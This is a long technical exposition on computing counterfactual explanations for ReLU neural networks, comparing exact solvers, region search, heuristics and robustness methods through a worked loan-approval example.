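Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, tested the local linear model without the region's inequalities on ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet, three large convolutional networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Each network was tested on 18 combinations of image, source class and target class, making 54 linear programs in total.

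Each program minimised the L1 size of the input change needed to make the target outscore the source by 0.1 under the local model, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. This can be solved exactly by moving the input value with the largest weight to its limit, then the next largest, and so on until the local model predicts the required margin.

All 54 solutions left the region, and the target class never outscored the source class. One solution was meant to turn a golden retriever into a tiger cat. The local model predicted that the cat would lead by 0.1, but the network gave the retriever 14.77 and the cat 2.27. This is the only case whose details survive. Armenta did not keep the records of the individual programs, so nobody can recompute the counts.

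The experiment shows that the shortcut fails, but not that these regions contain no counterfactuals, because none of the programs had to stay inside a region. A point outside the region can still change the decision, and the applicant at (1, 1.5) does get an approval by moving to (1, 2.7). Only running the network can confirm whether a given point outside the region changes the decision.

The L1 cost probably made the failure more likely, because it concentrates the change in a few places. The sizes Armenta reports for the retriever imply that at least 47 of the 150,528 input values changed, and that at least one moved by more than 90% of its full range. In all three networks, the first layer slides 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels across the image, two pixels at a time. Away from the edges, each input value therefore feeds between 576 and 1,024 hidden units in that layer alone, and the image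 leaves its region if any one of them switches.

Smaller steps can work better. DeepFool, one of the attacks Armenta ran on the same networks, also uses local linear models, but it recomputes the model after each step and stops when the class changes. The resulting image is a counterfactual, though the original image's local linear model does not explain the change of class.

Requiring the counterfactual to stay inside the region would restore the guarantee, but the inequalities that define the region are too large to write out. For 200,000 hidden units that depend on the whole image, they would contain about 30 billion weights and fill 120 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. The region also might not contain a counterfactual, because regions shrink as the number of hidden units grows, and the score gap between two unrelated classes can be large. In the ordinary convolutional networks of Croce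 and colleagues, the region boundary was almost always nearer to the input than the local decision line.

Small tabular networks have fewer units that can switch, so a region is often wide enough to contain both decisions. An easy way to find such a region is to look in a data set for two people with the same activation pattern but different decisions. Each is a counterfactual for the other, so the program has a solution for everyone in their region, unless limits on the features prevent it. Chu and colleagues' ten-unit image network, for example, had nearly all its training images in one region, so it could not have separated its two classes unless that region contained both decisions.

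However, regions can be narrow even for tabular data. In Barua and colleagues' small spam network, the test emails fell into hundreds of different regions. It makes sense to measure how often the program has a solution on a sample of real cases before relying on within-region counterfactuals.

### Staying inside the region or looking beyond it

A within-region counterfactual is easy to explain because the same linear rule gives both the original decision and the change needed to reverse it. The applicant at (1, 1.5) learns that x1 is now 1 and must exceed 3. Because the region is convex, the rule also holds at every point on the straight line between the original input and the counterfactual, so an applicant who gets halfway, to x1 = 2, can expect a score of −1.

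The disadvantage is that the change may be larger than necessary. For this applicant, the nearest approval is 1.107 away, and the counterfactual inside the region is 81% farther. However, explaining the nearest approval requires a second formula.

Even without finding the nearest counterfactual, we can bound how much closer it could be than the one we found. The Lipschitz certificate from the previous section guarantees that every point within 0.63 of the applicant is also refused, so our counterfactual, at distance 2, is at most 3.2 times as far away as the nearest one. If this ratio is close to 1, there is little to gain from searching further.

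If the ratio is large, checking every region would settle the question, but *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes listing all regions as generally infeasible, even for small networks. The counterfactual found within the input's region helps narrow the search. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* starts in that region and rules out any region that lies entirely farther away than the best counterfactual found so far.

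Whether to search outside the region depends on who will use the answer. An auditor who wants to know which rule the lender applied can stay inside the region. An applicant who intends to act on the answer would have to raise x1 by 2, and should at least be told that a smaller change might be enough.

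## Finding the nearest counterfactual across regions

Inside region 101, the applicant at (1, 1.5) gets approval by moving a distance of 2 to (3, 1.5). The nearest approval is in the neighbouring region 111, where the score is x1 + 3·x2 − 9. This formula gives −3.5 at the applicant's values, so the smallest change that brings it to 0 has length 3.5/√10, or about 1.107, and leads to (1.35, 2.55). The formula holds at this point because x2 is above 2. If x1 stands for income, scaled as before, the applicant would have to earn 53,500 instead of 70,000, but x2 would also have to rise to 2.55.

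The answer depends on how we measure the change:

| Length of the change | Nearest approval | Distance | Distance inside region 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean (L2) | (1.35, 2.55) | 1.107 | 2 |
| Total over all features (L1) | (1, 2.667) | 1.167 | 2 |
| Largest change in any one feature | (1.875, 2.375) | 0.875 | 2 |

The local linear model gives x2 a weight of zero, yet x2 accounts for three quarters of the total change in the Euclidean answer (1.05 out of 1.40) and all of it in the L1 answer. Someone who read only the local weights would look for the nearest approval in the wrong direction.

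With two features, we can find these points by drawing the regions. For larger networks, we can list every region, search outwards from the input, encode the whole network as one optimisation problem and give it to a solver, or search heuristically without proving that no nearer point exists.

### Listing every region

In *PICE*, Villani, Albini and colleagues (2024) list all regions, cut each one along the decision boundary and take the nearest point that belongs to another class. For the loan network, the decision boundary cuts three of the seven regions in two, which makes ten pieces. Three of these pieces contain approvals, and the nearest points in them are (3, 1.5) at a distance of 2, (0, 3) at 1.80 and (1.35, 2.55) at 1.107. The nearest counterfactual is therefore (1.35, 2.55).

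The difficult step is finding the regions without testing every pattern. PICE builds a tree for each layer, and each level of the tree fixes one more unit as on or off. At every branch, a linear program checks whether any input to the layer satisfies the choices made so far. If the first three units can't be off, on and on respectively, PICE skips every longer pattern that starts this way. It then checks which combinations of layer patterns can be produced by some input to the network.

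Villani and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of seven units on four data sets about income and credit: Adult, HELOC, Lending Club and German Credit. They explained up to 1,000 unfavourable decisions in each. The table shows the average Euclidean distance over successful searches and the time per counterfactual. Wachter's method follows the gradient of a formula that combines the size of the change with the difference between the network's output and the desired output. Carlini–Wagner and FAB are attacks designed to fool image classifiers.

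| Method | Adult: distance | Time | Success | Lending Club: distance | Time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICE | 0.064 | 64 s | 100% | 0.015 | 42 s | 100% |
| PICE, sampled regions only | 0.507 | 0.71 s | 100% | 4.528 | 0.67 s | 100% |
| Wachter | 0.687 | 0.28 s | 100% | 0.087 | 0.009 s | 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.335 | 0.19 s | 88% | 0.021 | 0.10 s | 82% |
| FAB | 0.128 | 0.0007 s | 11% | 0.036 | 0.001 s | 18% |

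On the Adult dataset, Wachter's method produces a change almost 11 times as large as necessary. PICE finds shorter distances but takes over 200 times as much computing time, although the paper's tables disagree on its time for Lending Club, with one giving 42 seconds and another 14. Because the regions don't depend on the applicant, a lender could list them once and reuse the list for every decision.

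The faster version samples random points around the input and searches only the regions they fall in. On Lending Club, its distances are about 50 times those of Wachter's method, although Villani and colleagues call them competitive. They prove a lower bound on the probability that the samples reach every region, but the bound depends on the volume of the smallest region, which can be tiny. A version restricted to inhabited regions, discussed in the next section, matched the full search's average distance on both data sets in about half a second.

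The distances in the table also treat categories as ordinary numbers, so the nearest point may mix several of them. Villani and colleagues then rounded each categorical feature to a single category and measured again, counting category changes as well. On Adult, the average distance was 6.76 for PICE and 7.01 for Wachter's method, so most of the advantage disappeared. The proof of minimality also doesn't cover the rounded points. For data with many categories, the search has to account for them from the start.

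### Searching outwards from the input

GeoCert, the method of Jordan and colleagues, avoids listing regions too far away to matter by keeping a queue of faces ordered by their distance from the input. At each step it takes the nearest face, examines the region on its other side and adds that region's faces to the queue. The part of the decision boundary inside a region also counts as a face, and the search ends when such a face reaches the front of the queue.

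| Distance | Face at the front of the queue | Region it opens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | x2 = 2, where h2 switches on | 111 |
| 0.75 | x1 = 0.25, where u switches off | 100 |
| 0.90 | x1 + 3·x2 = 6.25, where u switches off | 110 |
| 1.00 | x1 = 0, where h1 switches off | 000 |
| 1.107 | Decision boundary in region 111 | none, the search ends |

The search opens five of the seven regions, including the one it starts in. Two faces of region 110 tie at a distance of 0.90 because they meet at (0.25, 2), which is the nearest point to the applicant on both faces.

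The order guarantees the right answer because a straight line from the applicant to the nearest point on the decision boundary crosses only faces that are nearer than that point. GeoCert therefore opens all the regions along the line before it accepts any decision boundary farther away.

The simple formula from the section on boundary distances can underestimate the distance to a face. It gives 0.24 for the line x1 + 3·x2 = 6.25, but the face is only a short segment of that line and doesn't contain the nearest point. Finding the true distance of 0.90 takes a quadratic program (other norms need only a linear one). Jordan and colleagues avoid solving many of these programs by using the best counterfactual found so far as a cutoff. Once GeoCert has opened region 111, it has found an approval at distance 1.107 and can ignore every face farther away than that.

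GeoCert can also use a Lipschitz constant, which is 3.16 for the loan network, to improve the order of its search. Each point on a face gets a value equal to its distance from the input plus the absolute value of its score divided by the constant, which is the least further distance that could bring the score to 0. GeoCert queues each face by its smallest value. In the example, the face x2 = 2 gets 1.107 and the face x1 = 0.25 gets 1.62, because the score there is still −2.75. With this order, GeoCert opens only region 111 before it finishes.

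Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on two networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, with 70 and 40 hidden units. Over 128 images, it found the same average distances as a mixed-integer program but took longer. For Euclidean distance, GeoCert took 4.8 seconds on the first network and 21.9 on the second, compared with 4.0 and 5.8 for the mixed-integer program. In a set of example images, the changes GeoCert found were on average 31.6% smaller than those from the Carlini–Wagner attack.

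GeoCert's advantage is that it can be stopped at any time and still give a useful result, because the smallest value in its queue is always a distance within which the decision can't change. On a slightly larger network, with three hidden layers of 20 units, neither GeoCert nor the integer program finished within five minutes. By then, on the five images reported, GeoCert had certified distances between 1.36 and 2.50, while the integer program had certified only 1 or 2.

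That comparison is unfair to integer programming. Jordan and colleagues had the solver test only the distances 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, so it could not have certified 1.9. They argue that this technique provides no steadily improving lower bound, but a solver that minimises the distance directly does provide one, because it tracks how near a counterfactual could still be.

Outward search slows down quickly as networks grow. GeoCert searches regions in order of distance, so it has to examine every region closer to the input than the nearest counterfactual. In the digit networks discussed earlier, the decision boundary was probably hundreds of times farther away than the nearest region boundary, and a ball that reaches that far in a high-dimensional space can contain an enormous number of regions.

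### Encoding each ReLU with a binary variable

A mixed-integer program leaves the search through the regions to a general-purpose solver. It describes the network with linear constraints and gives each ReLU a variable δ that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on). The constraints need a lower and an upper limit on the unit's input. If x2 lies between −1 and 4, the input to h2, which is x2 − 2, lies between −3 and 2. Four constraints then describe h2 exactly:

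- h2 ≥ 0
- h2 ≥ x2 − 2
- h2 ≤ 2·δ
- h2 ≤ x2 − 2 + 3·(1 − δ)

If δ = 0, the first and third constraints force h2 to be 0, and the second requires x2 to be at most 2. If δ = 1, the second and fourth force h2 to equal x2 − 2, and the first requires x2 to be at least 2. h1 and u have the same kind of constraints, and the score must be at least 0. The solver minimises the distance from (1, 1.5) subject to all these constraints.

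Solvers use branch and bound. They first let every δ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy but allows values the real network can't produce. At x2 = 1.5, for example, δ = 0.5 allows h2 to be 1 instead of 0. In this relaxed problem the applicant is approved without any change, so the first lower bound on the distance is 0. The solver then splits the problem into two, one with h2 off and one with h2 on, and continues with the other units. It finds a minimum distance of 2 with h2 off and 1.107 with h2 on. Along the way it discards any branch whose lower bound exceeds the distance of a counterfactual it has already found.

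Tighter limits make the relaxation less permissive. If we allow changes of at most 1.2 in each feature, x2 lies between 0.3 and 2.7, and the relaxed h2 at x2 = 1.5 can be at most 0.35. If we allow changes of at most 0.4, h1 and u must stay on and h2 must stay off, so no binary variables remain.

Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues use this effect in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (2020). Their MIP-EXP method first searches a small range of distances and doubles its outer limit until the range contains a counterfactual, then repeatedly halves the range. For each range, it recomputes the smallest and largest possible inputs to every hidden unit, solving one linear program for each limit. Another method, MIP-OBJ, computes these limits once and minimises the distance in a single program.

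Simple interval arithmetic would give limits faster, but it treats the units as independent, so the limits become loose in deeper layers. Mohammadi and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds x1 + x2 to −x1 − x2. The result is always 0, but when both inputs are between −1 and 2, interval arithmetic gives limits of −6 and 6.

Integer programs handle categorical features and features that can change in only one direction more easily than GeoCert does, because such features add only a few variables and constraints. Mohammadi and colleagues also generate several counterfactuals for one person by requiring each new one to be at least a chosen distance from all earlier ones. All of these additions make the program harder to solve.

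### Logic solvers

MACE (Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues, 2020) instead writes the network as a logical formula. The formula for h2 is "either h2 = x2 − 2 and x2 − 2 ≥ 0, or h2 = 0 and x2 − 2 < 0". A satisfiability solver then checks whether there is an approval within a given distance, and MACE halves the range of possible distances after each check. For the applicant, with the L1 norm, the solver would find no approval within 1, but would find one within 2, 1.5 and 1.25. It would then find none within 1.125 and one within 1.1875. The nearest approval is therefore between 1.125 and 1.1875 away, which agrees with the exact distance of 1.167.

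Each "either/or" doubles the number of cases the solver may have to check. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, MACE's solver might never finish even for a network with 20 hidden units. They tried removing the units that can't switch within the current range before calling the logic solver. This saved time, but with the Euclidean norm the solver still failed on Adult and a credit data set, where the integer programs succeeded.

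Their main tests covered 500 people and used networks with two hidden layers of ten units each. The integer programs were much faster than MACE in these tests and found about the same distances. MIP-OBJ also found closer counterfactuals than DiCE, a popular gradient-based method, and took less time. DiCE was faster on larger networks, but its counterfactuals were much farther away. So there is now little reason to prefer a logic solver for finding nearest counterfactuals in a ReLU network.

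### Does integer programming guarantee the nearest counterfactual?

The method of Mohammadi and colleagues guarantees that its counterfactual is the nearest to within a chosen tolerance ε. Villani and colleagues describe this work as the closest to their own but wrongly write that it does not guarantee minimality. The constraints describe the network exactly, and MIP-OBJ stops only when it has proved that no counterfactual is nearer by more than ε. MIP-EXP halves its range until the remaining uncertainty is equally small. GeoCert's results support the guarantee, since its average distances matched those of an integer program to three decimals in all four comparisons.

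Mohammadi and colleagues report that rounding errors in the solver sometimes led to failures or to more distant counterfactuals. In theory, both MIP-OBJ and MIP-EXP should find a valid counterfactual for every person. On progressively deeper networks for the COMPAS data (on criminal defendants), MIP-OBJ found one for 99.1% of people on average and MIP-EXP for 93.7%. Both methods reached 100% on two other data sets.

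PICE is proven to find the nearest counterfactual exactly, with no ε, but it also relies on numerical solvers that work to a tolerance. Villani and colleagues' main experiments compared it with heuristics and attacks, not with an integer program. For a single decision, an integer program gives practically the same guarantee without listing all the regions.

### Why the problem is NP-hard

All these exact methods can take exponential time because the problem itself is hard. A ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle with yes/no variables and conditions such as "a or b or not c". Deciding whether some assignment satisfies every condition is a standard NP-hard problem. A fast general method for it would also solve a large class of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

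We give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable and add up these terms to form the score:

- for each variable a, |2a − 1| − 1, which is 0 if a is 0 or 1 and negative in between
- for each condition such as "a or b or not c", −ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)), which for inputs of 0 or 1 is 0 if the condition holds and −1 if it fails

Two ReLUs can compute an absolute value, so the network needs only one hidden layer. No term in the score can be positive, so the score reaches 0 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every condition holds. Suppose a score of at least 0 means approval and every input starts at 0.5. Then a counterfactual that changes no input by more than 0.5 exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

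*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) surveys such results. It defines the problem as deciding whether any change of size at most k leads to the desired class. A "yes" can be checked by running the network on the changed input, but a "no" has no such simple check because it covers every change up to that size. According to the survey, the problem is hard for most types of model, with exceptions such as single decision trees and monotonic classifiers.

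Artelt and colleagues also prove that, in several settings, it is hard even to find a change guaranteed to be within a fixed factor of the smallest. When features have limits, the puzzle shows why. A method that always returned a counterfactual at most ten times as far away as the nearest one, for example, would have to find a counterfactual whenever one exists, and so would solve the puzzle. Artelt and colleagues point out that these results matter for legislation, since a right to an explanation may be impossible to fulfil if the explanation takes too long to compute.

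NP-hardness describes how the worst-case solving time grows with network size, so the problem can still be easy for a particular network. Finding the nearest counterfactual often takes less than a second for small networks trained on tabular data.

### Searching without a proof

Heuristic methods look for a close counterfactual but can't rule out a closer one. The problem is easy inside any one region, so Croce and Hein's method picks random points near the input or near good counterfactuals it has already found, identifies each point's region and solves a quadratic program there. For the loan applicant, a single random point in region 111 would be enough to find the nearest approval.

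Croce and Hein choose regions by sampling random points. They decided against following the decision boundary from one region to the next because the best point in a region usually lies at a corner where several faces meet, and exponentially many regions can surround that corner. Random points also tend to fall in large regions, so a limited number of programs covers more of the space.

With Croce and Hein's settings, their method examines at most 1,531 regions. They compared it with an integer program on 50 images of digits and two networks, one with 50 hidden units and the other with 65. The method found the proven optimum every time, in about 2 seconds per image on one network and under half a second on the other. The counterfactuals found by the Carlini–Wagner attack were 3% to 7% farther away than the optimum on average, but about 45% farther in the worst cases. On larger networks, where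 the optimum is unknown, the method improved on Carlini–Wagner in nearly every experiment, by up to 9%.

*DASH* (Pal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) avoids the quadratic programs and starts by changing one feature at a time. It calculates the size of the step from the score gap and a limit on how fast the feature can change the score. For x2 this limit is 3 points per unit, so the applicant's gap of 2 requires a change of at least 0.667. A step of this size leads to (1, 2.167), where the score is −1.5.

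The applicant is still refused there, but the point is in region 111, so DASH can get that region's formula from it. DASH then uses the formula from two starting points. It continues from (1, 2.167) along the gradient and reaches an approval at (1.15, 2.617), 1.127 from the applicant. It also moves in the same direction from the original applicant and reaches (1.35, 2.55), the true nearest approval. DASH does this for many points at once, keeps the most promising ones for the next round and corrects every point to respect the limits on features. It accepts a counterfactual only after running the network on it.

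Pal and colleagues tested DASH on four tabular data sets, using networks 2 to 32 layers deep with 64 units per layer. In 94.6% of 9,000 searches, it came within 5% of the shortest distance any of the heuristics found, with a median time of 0.06 seconds. The closest competitor, which combines a standard gradient attack with repeated halving, did so in 41.1% of searches and took 0.3 seconds.

Comparing DASH with exact solvers is more informative, because the best result among heuristics may still be far from the true minimum. Pal and colleagues ran MIP-EXP and MIP-OBJ on the networks of depth 2, 4 and 8, with a limit of 60 seconds. An exact solver proved the optimum in 3,448 of 5,400 cases (64%). In these cases DASH always found a valid counterfactual, and its distance was within 1% of the optimum 82.7% of the time. The share within 5% was 99.0% for the L1 norm, 95.9% for the Euclidean norm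 and 92.3% for the largest change in any one feature.

These are probably the easier cases, since the solvers finished them within a minute. We don't know how close DASH comes in the remaining 36% or in deeper networks. It was also less successful on gene-expression data, where the network had more than 100,000 parameters. DASH did best with the L1 norm. With the other two norms, the gradient attack came within 5% of the best known distance every time, while DASH did so in only 69% to 87% of cases. Running both and keeping the closer valid result would be sensible.

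### Network sizes and the choice of method

The table lists the sizes for which exact methods have produced answers. The times come from different computers and tasks, so they give only rough orders of magnitude.

| Test | Hidden units | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| PICE, Villani and colleagues | 21 | 42 to 64 s per counterfactual |
| Integer programs, Mohammadi and colleagues | 20 in the main tests | Counterfactuals for all 500 people |
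| GeoCert, Jordan and colleagues | 40 and 70 | 5 to 22 s (Euclidean) |
| GeoCert and integer program, same authors | 60 | Neither finished in 5 minutes |
| Integer programs, Pal and colleagues | About 128 to 512 | 64% proved optimal within 60 s |

The number of units is a poor predictor of how long the search takes. In 2019, a solver failed on an image network with 784 inputs and 60 units, but solvers can now often handle tabular networks several times larger. Search time also depends on the distance to the nearest counterfactual, because fewer units could switch when it is close.

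An integer program is the natural choice for a network on tabular data with up to a few hundred units, especially if some features are categorical or fixed. Listing all regions makes sense only for very small networks, and only when someone also wants a complete map or has many decisions to explain. GeoCert is useful when the main goal is to certify a distance within which the decision holds and a partial answer is enough. A heuristic is the only practical option for larger networks or for a website that must respond immediately.

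We can limit how far a heuristic's answer is from optimal if we have a separate lower bound on the distance to the nearest counterfactual. For example, the applicant's Lipschitz certificate guarantees that no approval is closer than 0.63, so an approval found at 1.127 is at most 1.8 times as far away as the nearest one. A heuristic's answer can also speed up an integer program, which can then ignore everything farther away.

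### Changing the fewest features

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* looks for a minimal set of features to change instead of a short distance. A set is minimal if no smaller part of it could change the decision on its own. For the loan applicant, x1 alone is such a set, and so is x2 alone. The nearest approval, at (1.35, 2.55), changes both features, so it doesn't qualify.

The explanation also includes which features have to stay as they are. If the applicant raises x2 to 2.7, x1 must stay at 1, because someone with the same x2 and an x1 of 0 would be refused. If the applicant raises x1 to 3.1 instead, the lender approves whatever x2 is. The explanation therefore guarantees approval for a range of inputs, which a single nearest point can't do. However, it doesn't measure effort, since raising x1 to 3.1 is almost twice as large a change as moving to the nearest approved point.

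The method computes such an explanation through a series of yes/no queries to a solver. It starts with all features free to change, then fixes them one at a time at their original values, checking whether the decision can still change. If so, the feature stays fixed. This produces a minimal set of features to change and an altered input that changes the decision. The method then checks, for each unchanged feature, whether the new decision would hold if that feature varied freely. The number of queries grows linearly with the number of features, though each query can be hard to solve.

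The experiments covered 21 tabular data sets and 3,755 decisions, using ReLU networks with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units. The solver finished every case within its five-minute limit, taking 0.31 seconds on average and 28 seconds at most. The explanations changed 2.1 features on average, and half changed only one. The explanations also had to hold another 20.6 features fixed on average, so the guaranteed range is often narrow. Choosing a changed input farther from the decision boundary reduced that average only to 19.3.

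Minimal sets aren't always the smallest, because a different set may have fewer members. DiCE changed fewer features in about 20% of cases, although its average was almost the same. The method of Wachter and colleagues changed 20 features on average, largely because it isn't designed to leave features unchanged.

### Checking the solver's answer

The small constraint violations that integer-programming solvers accept can have large effects. Gurobi, the solver that Mohammadi and colleagues used, by default treats a value within 0.00001 of a whole number as whole. With the limits given above, δ = 0.00001 lets h2 reach at most 0.00002 when it should be 0, which is harmless. But with carelessly chosen limits of −1,000,000 and 1,000,000, the same δ would let h2 reach 10. The solver could then report that the applicant at (1, 1.5) is already approved.

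Running the original network on the returned input exposes this kind of error. The test should use the values the applicant will receive, after any rounding to whole euros or whole years. The test also catches answers that lie exactly on the decision boundary, which PICE returns by design. On the Adult dataset, its outputs were within about 10⁻¹² of a tie, so rounding could decide the class. For the loan applicant, requiring a margin of 0.1 moves the answer from (1.35, 2.55) to (1.36, 2.58), which is 1.138 from the original input.

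The solver's final status determines what we can conclude from its result. If it stops early, it usually reports the best distance found and a lower bound, and the difference between them is the optimality gap. With a best distance of 1.127 and a lower bound of 1.05, we could tell the applicant that an approval exists at 1.127 and that none is nearer than 1.05, but not that the one at 1.127 is the nearest. If the solver runs out of time without finding a counterfactual, one may still exist. We can rule one out only if the solver reports that the constraints contradict each other, and only for the limits and margin that the program used.

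Running the network confirms that a counterfactual works, but not that it is the nearest. A fast heuristic can help check this. If it finds a valid counterfactual that is closer than the supposed minimum by more than the permitted gap, the program or the solver has an error. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest comparing their two formulations for the same reason, and found that MIP-EXP gave more stable distances.

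## Making an exact counterfactual plausible and durable

For the applicant at (1, 1.5), the nearest approval is at (1.35, 2.55), where income is 53,500 and the score is exactly 0. Someone who reaches x2 = 2.55 but earns only 53,400 is refused again. Someone who meets both targets is also refused if the lender has since retrained the network and the decision boundary has moved even slightly the wrong way. The calculation also does not take into account whether anyone with such values has ever applied.

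The first two problems affect every exact optimum, because the nearest counterfactual always lies on the decision boundary. Villani and colleagues drew 1,000 points from a small box around each of PICE's counterfactuals and counted how many received the new decision. About half did (50.1% on Adult and 51.7% on HELOC), as expected when a nearly flat boundary runs through the middle of the box.

### Leaving room for small errors

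PICE addresses this by continuing a little farther in the same direction. Extending the applicant's change by 10% leads to (1.385, 2.655), where the score is 0.35 and the nearest refusal is 0.35/√10, or about 0.11, away. In experiments by Villani and colleagues, this kind of extension raised the share of nearby points that received the new decision to 98.8% on Adult and 98.5% on HELOC.

The extension doesn't guarantee any particular safety radius, because in other networks the line may run close to a corner of the approved area or leave it again. The radius must be calculated separately, using the two distances from the section on region boundaries. Here the nearest region boundary is 0.655 away, farther than the decision boundary, so the radius of 0.11 is exact.

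Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, reverse the order. They fix the size of the errors first and then look for the nearest point that tolerates all of them. Since there are infinitely many possible errors, the method builds up a list of the harmful ones, starting with no error at all:

1. Find the nearest point that gets approval under every error on the list.
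2. Find the permitted error that lowers this point's score the most. If it causes a refusal, add it to the list and return to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

Suppose the applicant may miss each target by up to 0.1. Step 1 gives (1.35, 2.55), and the worst error lowers both features by 0.1, for a score of −0.4. With this error on the list, step 1 gives (1.39, 2.67), at a distance of 1.233. The worst error now leaves the score at exactly 0, so the search ends. The lender can tell the applicant that any income from 52,900 to 54,900 combined with any x2 from 2.57 to 2.77 will lead to approval. The new target is about 11% farther from the applicant than the nearest approval.

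Both steps solve a mixed-integer program, but step 1 needs another copy of the network's constraints for every error on the list. Maragno and colleagues tested 20 cases on each of three data sets, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per case. With 4 or 8 features and errors limited separately in each feature, searches on networks of up to 100 hidden units took less than six seconds on average. With 34 features, half the searches on the 100-unit network reached the time limit, and the points they had found by then had almost no safety radius.

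They also compared their method with a gradient-based one on networks with 50 hidden units, using ten cases per data set and a required Euclidean radius of 0.2. The gradient-based method reached this radius in 0%, 0% and 30% of cases on the three data sets, and theirs did so in 100%, 80% and 100%.

Keeping the whole set of errors inside one region takes less computation. Each inequality then needs extra slack equal to the permitted error times the dual norm of its weights, and a single program without binary variables finds the nearest suitable point. Maragno and colleagues tried this for decision trees, whose leaves also have flat faces. The method was faster, but its counterfactuals were farther away, especially when the permitted errors were large. For the loan applicant it gives the same answer, (1.39, 2.67), because the whole square of possible errors fits inside region 111.

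### Surviving a retrained model

A counterfactual that tolerates errors in its features can still fail when the network changes. Maragno and colleagues illustrate this with a linear rule that ignores x1 and approves when x2 is at least 1. An applicant with x1 = 20 who moves to (20, 1.1) is safe against errors of up to 0.1. But if retraining changes the weight of x1 from 0 to −0.01, the score becomes −0.2 + 1.1 − 1 = −0.1, and the lender refuses. (Their published calculation contains a sign error. With these numbers, it would put the applicant at x1 = 5, where the approval survives. Any x1 above 10 proves the point.)

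*Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) describes a mortgage applicant who makes the recommended changes while the lender retrains its model. If the new model refuses the application, the lender has contradicted itself and may be liable. The paper's method replaces every weight and bias with an interval, such as its current value plus or minus 0.01, and calculates the range of scores the counterfactual could receive. If the lowest possible score still means approval, every network whose parameters lie in the intervals would approve the counterfactual.

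The table shows the results of this test for the extended counterfactual at (1.385, 2.655). All parameters may change, including weights that are currently zero. For example, the lowest value of h1 in the third column is 0.99·1.385 − 0.01·2.655 − 0.01, or about 1.335.

| Quantity | Current network | Lowest value, parameters ±0.01 | Lowest value, parameters ±0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1.385 | 1.335 | 1.284 |
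| h2 | 0.655 | 0.605 | 0.554 |
| u | 3.100 | 2.869 | 2.640 |
| score | 0.350 | 0.080 | −0.183 |

The approval holds under any change of up to 0.01 but not under every change of up to 0.02. Extending the original change by 20% instead of 10%, to (1.42, 2.76), raises the lowest score at ±0.02 to 0.147, so this point passes both tests.

For larger networks, Jiang and colleagues compute the range with a mixed-integer program. The computed range may be wider than the true one, so a counterfactual that passes the test is guaranteed to be robust, but one that fails may be robust too. They propose two ways to find counterfactuals that pass. One repeatedly adjusts the output of an existing method, and the other, RNCE, also aims to stay close to the data. In a comparison of eleven methods, all of RNCE's counterfactuals were robust. Among the robust methods, one version of the iterative method produced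 the counterfactuals closest to the original inputs.

The guarantee holds only while the parameters stay within the chosen intervals, and retraining from scratch can easily move them outside. For example, swapping h1 and h2, along with their connections, changes some parameters by 2 but leaves every decision the same. Intervals wide enough to include this swap would also include networks that refuse almost everyone. The method is therefore better suited to small updates that start from the current weights. For a full retraining, a lender can train several networks and test the counterfactual on each, which gives evidence that it will remain valid but doesn't prove it.

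### High confidence far from the data

All these remedies move the counterfactual farther past the decision boundary, where the network is usually more confident. But a ReLU network's confidence can be highest in regions with no data, so high confidence does not show that the counterfactual is realistic.

A straight line through the input space crosses finitely many regions, so it eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on the score is a linear function of the distance travelled, so if the score is rising, it rises without limit and the predicted probability approaches 1. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that confidence approaches 1 in almost every direction, provided that no two classes have the same weights in the final region.

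In the loan network, an applicant with x1 = 23 and x2 = 1.5 has a score of 20. With a sigmoid output, the probability of refusal would be about two in a billion, even if the lender had never seen an x1 above 4. In region 000, by contrast, the weights are all zero, so confidence stays constant at any distance.

Requiring a higher score protects a counterfactual against some errors and model changes, but making it plausible requires information about where real cases lie.

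### Searching only where there are data

One way to use this information is to search only regions that contain data points. PICE's plausible variant does this, and the user can choose the minimum number of points a region must contain. The restriction saves a lot of time, as the previous section showed, but it hardly affected plausibility. Averaged over four data sets, one outlier detector accepted 89.2% of the variant's counterfactuals and 89.1% of those from the full search, and another accepted 95.5% of both. Both detectors accepted slightly more of the counterfactuals from Wachter's method, which ignores the data.

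The two PICE versions often returned the same point. A region that contains data can also extend far beyond that data. For example, the approved point (3.1, −500) is in region 101 with the applicant at (1, 1.5), but there may be no real applicants near it.

Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2024), in *Manifold-Aligned Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks*, search only regions that contain a data point with the desired decision, so each region contains at least one counterfactual. To save time, they limit the search to the regions whose qualifying data points are closest to the applicant, using five regions in the main experiments.

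They also add a constraint on the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are. In the simplest version, suppose a counterfactual is 0.3 from the nearest data point, which is 0.1 from its own nearest neighbour. The factor is then 0.3/0.1 = 3. A limit of 1 would require the counterfactual to be within 0.1 of the data point. This version needs one extra binary variable per data point, so the constraint takes a lot of computation for large data sets.

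The table shows results for 20 people from the Adult data, using six-layer networks. Distances are Euclidean.

| Method | 50 units per layer: distance | Outliers | Time | 200 units per layer: distance | Outliers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest real record with the desired decision | 0.50 | 30% | 0.5 s | 0.61 | 15% | 0.5 s |
| Five regions | 0.36 | 35% | 0.7 s | 0.48 | 20% | 15 s |
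| Five regions, outlier constraint | 0.44 | 20% | 0.8 s | 0.54 | 10% | 20 s |

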